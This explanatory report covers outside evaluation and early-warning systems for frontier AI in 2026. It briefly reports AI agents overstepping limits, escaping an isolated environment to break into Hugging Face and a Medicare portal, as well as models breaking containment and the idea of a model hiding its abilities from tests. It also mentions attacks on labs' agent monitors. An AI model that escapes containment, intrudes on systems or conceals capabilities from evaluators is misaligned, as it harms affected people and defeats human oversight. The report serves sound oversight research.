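AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence. It shares findings with regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of the two bodies, since developers choose what to publish and some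 of CAISI's findings may be classified. AISI's influence also depends partly on personal connections, so it could lose that influence under a new government even if no law changed.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

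Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but generally tries to share it, with internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. The six work separately from the rest of METR, including METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic.

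Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the parties agreed on in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR's tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is the closest to a commercial auditor in the scheme and is working on a wider arrangement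 that would include model evaluations and adversarial testing.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could therefore revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too small for the job anyway. Both points seem right, but an invited evaluator that can publish its conclusions can still embarrass the company, as METR did three weeks later.

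### What METR found

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The project behind them began earlier in the year and was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The project is still the best available example of what outsiders can do with deep access.

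METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. For its main measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale.

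Anthropic's later rate of improvement was 1.9 times its earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

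METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves little weight. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for drawing conclusions about risk from a survey of staff.

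The access mattered because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump at Mythos. An evaluation body without access to internal models would have warned governments later and with less certainty.

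The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated purpose of protecting information that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose the redactions. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give competitors a "roadmap". This is a serious argument because faster progress was the risk that worried METR.

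Evaluations can be published with less redaction than this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR looked mainly at how the agents might misbehave. The more an investigation depends on how a company improves its models, the more of it the company will want to hide.

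The second November report was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read both the public and private versions of the risk report, which Anthropic published in August. Publicly, Anthropic had called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration,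 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Only someone who had read both versions could have made that comparison. METR (2026) had also found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR kept its access afterwards.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" too. The first agreements, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower than that promise.

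| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards | One training run; the parties are still negotiating the scope of a second study | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
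| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | It can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI using Goodfire's software | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit assessor, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

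Outside critics focused on who the assessors may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

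Employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. He thinks this could discourage others from talking to assessors, whether or not the dismissals were justified. All three commentators regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

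Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case. The magazine is hardly neutral, since its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the article describes an earlier investigation that shows why time and access matter. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To investigate, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit got six days on site, spread over three visits. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

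The agreements have some strengths. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's complete report, including anything left out of the public version, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some power over the company, although the agreement does not oblige it to act on the report.

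### The Joint Commitment

OpenAI partly attributed its new programme to a pact it had signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. President Trump published the pact as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI changed its acronym that autumn.

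Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
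- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This resembles financial control at large companies, where the external auditor reports to a board committee and not to the managers it audits. It would give evaluators somebody who has to listen to their findings. But the pact is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking it.

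The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the signatories (CNA, 2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself.

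Oddly, companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards the auditors would check them against. Each company will write its own standards.

### What an auditor can check without a standard

A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules that somebody else wrote, but an AI auditor has no agreed rules for how safe a model must be or how a developer should prove it.

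Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its own promises. Amodei described this as part of the embedded evaluators' role, along with reporting incidents and assessing training. However, thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices. A company can also make such an audit easier to pass by promising little.

An auditor can examine whether a company's evidence supports its claims, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports, or attack a control to see whether it holds. METR has also attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one is harder to interpret because there is no agreed figure for how much effort is enough.

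Auditors can also follow a standard for their own conduct. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can then see how much freedom the evaluators had, but they still have no standard for judging the model.

The dispute over Anthropic's factor of two shows what is missing. Let r be the pace of progress relative to an earlier period, and s the share of the increase that AI caused. One simple way to define the speed-up from AI alone is

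1 + s(r − 1).

With METR's estimates of r = 1.9 and s = 0.8, this gives 1.72. At the upper end of METR's confidence interval, r = 2.8, it gives 2.44. An auditor who had to certify whether AI had doubled the pace of research could defend either answer, and could also change the answer by choosing another benchmark or another way to divide the credit. A standard would have to settle the definition, the data and the treatment of uncertainty before anyone knew the result.

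### The independence problem

In every arrangement with a closed developer, the company under test has some influence over the tester. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, control their access and supply computing power or tokens. OpenAI also screens individual staff. Both companies negotiate over publication, and Reuters reported in October that they had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had become more open as talks went on. Embedded evaluators would struggle to meet the definition of independence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which rules out undue influence of this kind.

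Funding is the most familiar concern, and METR largely avoids it by relying on donations. Access may matter more. An evaluator that exists to study frontier models needs developers to invite it back and knows that rivals would accept milder terms, so it may soften its wording without being asked. A possible acquisition is another kind of pressure. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

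Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Such strict rules would probably exclude many of the people best able to do the work, because the field is small and its members have often worked together.

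Nobody has measured how much these arrangements change results. METR's reports on Anthropic are evidence against the view that evaluators want above all to please their hosts, since an evaluator with that aim would not have published them. But the reports come from one unusually well-funded organisation that refuses payment, and they cannot show what evaluators left out of other reports.

### Proposed remedies

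The simplest remedy is public money. A government institute has no commercial reason to please a developer, and it can work with secrets that a company would never show to a private auditor. Congress has considered authorising $100 million for CAISI, but the bill that has advanced is limited to $20 million by a House spending rule. A publicly funded tester also depends on politicians, and CAISI's experience in 2026 shows how quickly they can remove its director or silence it. Governments have commercial interests too, and some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department because that department's main mission is economic growth. More money would also not give CAISI a right of access to developers, who would still admit it voluntarily.

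Another option is a federally funded research and development centre, which a university or nonprofit runs under a long-term contract with a US government agency. Several national laboratories work this way. US procurement rules require such centres to operate independently and without conflicts of interest, and let them see sensitive government and supplier data that ordinary contractors cannot. They can usually pay more than the civil service, which matters when competing with AI companies for staff. Lawmakers have discussed the Department of Energy, which sponsors many of these laboratories, as a possible home for CAISI. However, the centre would answer to the agency that renews its contract, so it would be only partly independent of politics. Its privileged access also comes from its relationship with the government, so a developer that sells nothing to the government would have no duty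 to give it access.

Under a licensing system, private organisations would do the testing and a public body would decide which of them are competent and independent. CAISI would have this role under a draft federal bill, which would require frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice. Licensing can exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest, and the threat of losing a licence gives an auditor a reason to resist its client. But the client would still choose and pay the auditor. Credit rating agencies in the United States were officially recognised and paid by the banks whose securities they rated, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. A regulator could remove much of this problem by assigning auditors to companies and collecting the fees itself, but this would need a larger bureaucracy.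 The regulator would also still need a standard for judging whether an auditor had done its work badly.

Graded assurance levels are less ambitious. Each audit would carry a label showing how much evidence lay behind it, from a short test of the public model up to continuous work inside the company with access to training. Anthropic's three tiers are a rough version, written by the company being examined. Common levels would stop a developer from presenting a six-week pilot as a full audit, and an insurer or regulator could ask for a higher level when the stakes were greater. But buyers and journalists may read a high level as a sign that the model is safe, when it describes only how thoroughly the auditors could examine it. A single scale would also hide a conflict between access for auditors and openness to outsiders. METR's November assessment would rank near the top for access, but outsiders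 can check less of its evidence than they can in many tests of a public model.

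## How a test result becomes an early warning

A test result becomes an early warning when it reaches someone who can act on it in time, which takes six steps. Evaluators choose an indicator, a measurement that rises before the danger arrives, such as the longest hacking task a model can finish. They set a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a stated action is due. When a model crosses the threshold, they confirm the result with another test, write a report and get it to a recipient. The recipient then responds, for example by repairing software or limiting access to the model.

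Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that tools for finding dangerous abilities have become more sophisticated, but far less exists to get a finding to the right defenders and produce a remedy in time to help.

A failure at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows how a good finding can go unanswered. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found internal CISA access keys in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nobody answered his nine notification emails, and he also tried a CISA platform meant for flaws in other organisations' software. CISA learned of the leak on 15 May 2026, when a journalist asked about it. It then lost more time writing a response plan, because it had none for such an incident.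 The agency later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Receiving security warnings is a large part of CISA's job, so an AI evaluator with a less familiar kind of finding could easily fare worse.

The response to a warning can fail too. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a committee of British MPs how they would react if AISI or the intelligence services warned them about a model. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would check the warning immediately and could halt the training or release of a model it controlled. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that they do not always control models that other companies host. These answers also leave the developer to decide what counts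 as convincing.

Existing government reporting systems are poorly suited to dangerous AI abilities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. A model that passes a hacking test in a laboratory has not caused an incident. Unless a government writes a separate rule for such findings, they will usually be disclosed through information sharing, which depends on goodwill.

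### Lead time

How early a warning must come depends on how fast the ability grows and how long defenders need to prepare. In a hypothetical example, a model becomes dangerous when it can finish hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours. The longest task that models can finish doubles every 4 months, defenders need 6 months to prepare, and evaluators run the test every 2 months.

In the worst case, a model crosses the alarm level the day after a test and nobody notices for 2 months. The defenders then need their 6 months, so the alarm level must be 8 months of growth below the danger level. Let D be the danger level, L the time that defences take, t the interval between tests and d the doubling time. The alarm must sound at

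D / 2^((L + t)/d) = 16 / 2^((6 + 2)/4) = 4 hours.

A model that can manage a 4-hour task does not look dangerous when the danger level is 16 hours, so officials will be tempted to wait. If they wait until a model can manage a 12-hour task, they will have less than two months before models reach the danger level, even if they test on the day that happens.

The other steps in the chain also take time. If confirmation and reporting take a month each, the alarm must be set at 2.8 hours. Testing every month instead of every two would allow the original 4-hour alarm to rise to 4.8 hours, while cutting the defenders' time from 6 months to 3 would allow it to rise to 6.7. In this example, a government that can fund only one improvement gains more from faster repairs than from more frequent tests.

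The doubling time is the least certain number in the formula. AISI has already cut its estimate for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7. With a doubling time of eight months, the formula puts the alarm at 8 hours. If ability were really doubling every 4.7 months, it would reach 16 hours 4.7 months after passing 8. The next test might not come for two months, which would leave defenders 2.7 months to do six months of work. Evaluators who are unsure should therefore use the shortest doubling time they think plausible and accept that some alarms will come too early.

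The formula also assumes smooth progress, but models arrive one at a time, and a new one can jump from below the alarm level to above the danger level. Testing partly trained versions, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended, makes this less likely. Another assumption is that the danger starts on the day the first model reaches 16 hours. If one developer has that model and guards it well, the public danger may begin only when others catch up. Adding a four-month lag, the low end of AISI's estimate for open models in July 2026, would raise the alarm level from 4 hours to 8. Allowing for this lag is risky because a thief could copy the guarded model on the first day.

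Some defences take too long to put in place for any alarm of this kind to work. If defenders needed five years to replace a piece of infrastructure, the formula would put the alarm level at about one second of expert work. They would have to start replacing it based on a forecast, before any model showed a skill worth measuring.

### False alarms

Early warnings flag many models that turn out to be harmless. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 25 per cent of the others. Per 100 models, it will produce on average 4.75 correct alarms and 23.75 false ones, so only about one flagged model in six is dangerous. Defenders who respond urgently to every alarm will soon stop doing so.

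A second test reduces the share of alarms that are false. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If evaluators raise the alarm only when both tests flag a model, they will have about 4.3 correct alarms and 1.2 false ones for every 100 models tested, so nearly four in five alarms will be right. However, they will also miss about 0.73 dangerous models per 100 tested, up from 0.25 with the first test alone.

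Because a warning needs less proof than a restriction, evaluators can alert defenders when one test flags a model, but wait until both do before anyone delays its release. The figures also depend on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 in 100 is dangerous, a model flagged by both tests will be dangerous about 41 per cent of the time, so an evaluation body that tests many ordinary models should expect more false alarms for each real one.

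These gains depend on the tests being independent. Suppose both tests use written questions about viruses, and either can wrongly flag a harmless model that has memorised textbooks. If every harmless model the second test flags is one the first also flagged, the pair will produce 4.75 false alarms instead of 1.2, and about half its alarms will be wrong.

A shared blind spot does more damage when officials use the tests to conclude that a model is safe. Suppose the first test misses 5 per cent of dangerous models, the second misses 10 per cent, and officials treat a model as safe only if both tests clear it. If the tests are independent, 0.5 per cent of dangerous models will pass both. If the second test misses everything that the first misses, 5 per cent will. A model that recognises tests and hides its ability could pass both, and a third test of the same kind would not help.

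Using a different kind of evidence is an easier way to get independence than adding more questions. A laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues can provide an independent check on written biology tests, but it takes so long that, by the lead-time formula, the alarm level would have to be much lower.

### Coordinated disclosure

Someone has to receive the warnings, and in June 2024 a group of policy researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a system for this called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities can serve both attack and defence. The idea comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately so that it can be fixed before it becomes public.

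The system has three roles. Finders discover the ability. They may be the developer's own testers, outside evaluators such as METR, government scientists or independent researchers. A coordinator, preferably a US government office, collects the reports, judges how serious they are and passes them on to defenders, who act on them. Each type of threat would have a working group run by a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons, and the National Security Council would take over if hundreds or thousands of lives were at risk. The designers expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and thought that 15 staff and about $8 million a year would be enough to start.

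In one hypothetical case, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, the country's attacks achieve very little.

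This account assumes that attackers either don't know about the ability or don't have a model with it. Releasing such a model with open weights gives them access to it, and a dramatic news report can make them aware of the ability.

The designers saw several ways the system could fail. Companies might keep quiet because they fear leaks or legal trouble. Some tests may themselves be crimes, such as checking whether a model can work out classified nuclear secrets. Vague definitions could lead nervous companies to report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. The coordinator would also be an attractive target for spies because it stores details of dangerous abilities. No agency was clearly responsible for threats such as deception or models acting on their own, so the coordinator might have to handle them itself. Small improvements could also add up without any one of them setting off an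 alarm, so some of the experts wanted continuous monitoring.

The main problem is still the lack of a coordinator. The 2024 design relied partly on reporting duties in a presidential order that the US government has since revoked. Mehta points out that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office that received reports under that order, has authority to require reports of AI incidents.

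### A system modelled on bank supervision

Coordinated disclosure deals with one finding at a time. Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, adds a way to notice danger building up across several companies. It borrows from Basel III, the international standards for banks written after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to risks that many banks shared. Basel III requires a bank to hold more capital when its assets are riskier, and still more when lending is booming.

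The system's first layer keeps the finders, coordinator and defenders of the 2024 design, but applies them to models that companies use internally. Reports would cover dual-use abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as theft, and alignment failures. The coordinator would look for patterns that no single company could see. For example, it would raise a signal if the same type of jailbreak worked at two or more companies within one reporting period, or if several companies crossed a stated threshold at about the same time.

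The second layer decides how much protection each model needs, using three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the effective computing power used in training. A and R both range from 0 to 1. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many systems and users it can affect. Suppose C is 100 and A is 0.8. In an isolated test environment with R at 0.05, the model scores 4. If the company connects the model to its code and cloud accounts and R rises to 0.5, the score is 40, and the company must add protection even though the model has not changed.

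The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the time that experts have spent attacking the model. It multiplies each hour by one weight for the tester's independence and another for their access to the model. Mehta's illustrative access weights run from 1 for full access to 0.2 for the public interface. If fully independent testers spend 1,000 hours on the public interface, their work counts as 200 hours, while the same work with full access counts as 1,000. A company can therefore lower its requirements by giving independent testers more access. This is a clever design because it gives developers a reason to grant the access that evaluators now have to negotiate for.

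The third, an Alignment Robustness Score, measures whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests and following its rules under pressure. A high ECAR, few red-team hours or a low robustness score would trigger larger "buffers", meaning tighter network isolation, fewer tools for the model, slower deployment or more independent audits. Requirements would tighten across the industry when abilities were rising quickly and relax when progress slowed. A company whose failure could damage the wider AI industry would face stricter rules for all its models.

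Mehta names seven ways in which the system could fail, each with remedies.

| Failure | What could happen | Some of Mehta's remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by industry | Companies hire former officials and shape the rules | Waiting periods before officials may join a developer; technical experts inside government |
| Abuse by the state | Officials use safety reports to spy on or punish companies | Legal limits on using the data; judicial review; laws that expire unless renewed |
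| Advantage for large companies | Only they can afford to comply | Requirements that grow with capability; grants and free compliance tools |
| Uneven adoption between countries | Developers move to lenient countries | Shared baseline standards; mutual recognition |
| Slower innovation and hidden work | Strict rules delay useful research or push it underground | Rules only for frontier projects and key computing providers; cost-benefit reviews |
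| Incentives to race | Companies hurry to cross a threshold before rules tighten, or hide progress | Gradual increases; audits and penalties for false reports |
| Gaming the measures | Scores improve while the risk stays the same | Standard scoring tables; publication of both the company's score and the standard one |

Judging by the experience of banks, gaming is the most likely failure. Banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing convenient assumptions in their own risk models, until regulators limited how far the results could fall below a standard calculation. AI developers would have the same motive, and fewer outsiders could check their calculations.

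Abuse by the state is harder to remedy because any government would be tempted to misuse a coordinator that sees every frontier developer's secrets. Mehta concedes that the suggested limits only reduce this risk, and that a future government could inherit a voluntary reporting system and use it for other purposes.

The comparison with banks fails in several ways, as Mehta acknowledges. Nobody can audit a model's abilities the way accountants check a balance sheet. AI developers have no equivalent of the markets that continually reprice a bank's risk. A central bank can lend money when a bank's buffers fail, but there is no such rescue from a model that has spread out of control. Precise-looking ratios could therefore reassure people without good reason. The measures are still a proposal, which Mehta plans to test by simulating incidents such as insider theft and comparing response times with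 and without the system.

Another weakness of ECAR is that it gives a low score to a model in an isolated environment, on the assumption that the isolation holds. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping such an environment. Mehta would apply a small minimum R to highly capable models, which helps, but someone still has to choose that minimum before knowing how well the isolation works.

### Europe's qualified alert

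The European Union has written one version of the warning channel into law. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, which include a presumption based on the computing power used in training. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must give its reasons and the relevant facts.

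The AI Office has two weeks to decide how to handle a complete alert, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, ask the developer for safety measures or close the alert. This channel fixes what went wrong at CISA, since it has a named recipient, a secure way to submit evidence and a deadline. But the deadline does not oblige the AI Office to act, and the Office can delay the start of the two weeks by asking for more information, because the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.

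The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. This is a weaker tool than an alert, but it needs the support of only a third of the members. The AI Office can refuse. The request could still matter more in practice, because an alert needs concrete facts and most panel members have no access to unreleased models.

The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert yet. The Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026, and the panel's power to issue alerts began to apply on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no qualified alert but reports that panel members had since supplied questions for the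 AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

The AI Office could act without an alert from the panel. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office had already sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, some of them about safety testing and monitoring. The panel has so far helped to investigate incidents that were already public, and nobody yet knows whether it would raise an alarm before an incident.

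### Three warnings from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The chain from test result to response worked fairly well. AISI's step counts had shown the trend in advance, its published result gave defenders a reason to hurry, and Glasswing gave some of them the model to work with.

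The warning depended on Anthropic's restraint. The model already existed when the public heard of it, so defenders had only until Anthropic released it or a rival matched it. By July, Kimi K3 had also completed a run of AISI's "The Last Ones", so a defender who needed six months from April would not have been ready.

Anthropic also chose who got access to the model, which was the most useful form of the warning. Agence Europe reports that the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission could not demand access at the time, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, pointed out that it would be able to in August. Countries and companies that Anthropic left out had to rely on published summaries. Later in the year the US government placed its own restrictions on Mythos and its successor, Fable, which moved the case from warning to control.

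The warnings about cryptography came from research. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explains that lattice mathematics underpins two major standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Speculation had started some days earlier. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* noted talk of mathematical breakthroughs that could undermine encryption, and Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement.

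After Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses their models had found, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

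This is close to the 2024 design, because a developer found a dangerous result and reported it privately to a government with the expertise to understand it. But part of the secret leaked within days, and the recipient has mixed interests, since the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. People in every country rely on the same encryption standards, and one government can now hear first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

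The case also shows a limit of scheduled testing. People found the weaknesses by using strong models on hard mathematical problems. A standard cyber evaluation, in which a model attacks known flaws in a practice network, would probably have missed them. Replacing an encryption standard worldwide takes years, so the work has to begin before any alarm.

The third warning came too late to help the people it concerned. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The newspaper El Cronista reports that independent researchers, rather than the technology companies, discovered both this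 breach and the one at Hugging Face. If OpenAI missed an intrusion by its own agent, its monitoring failed. Any delay in telling the Australian government after the breach was discovered was a reporting failure.

Three months is a long time in the lead-time example, where ability nearly doubles over that period. The breach was also useful evidence for other governments, since an agent that can enter one health portal can try another. The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the year's incidents "early warning shots". An incident that nobody reports warns only the company responsible, and at the same event Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported mandatory incident reporting.

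A national coordinator may not be the right recipient for a warning about an agent that crosses a border. In September, 22 countries signed a declaration indicating a need for an independent supervisory body, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would still have to agree on the thresholds and on who reports to the institution.

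### Models that stay inside the company

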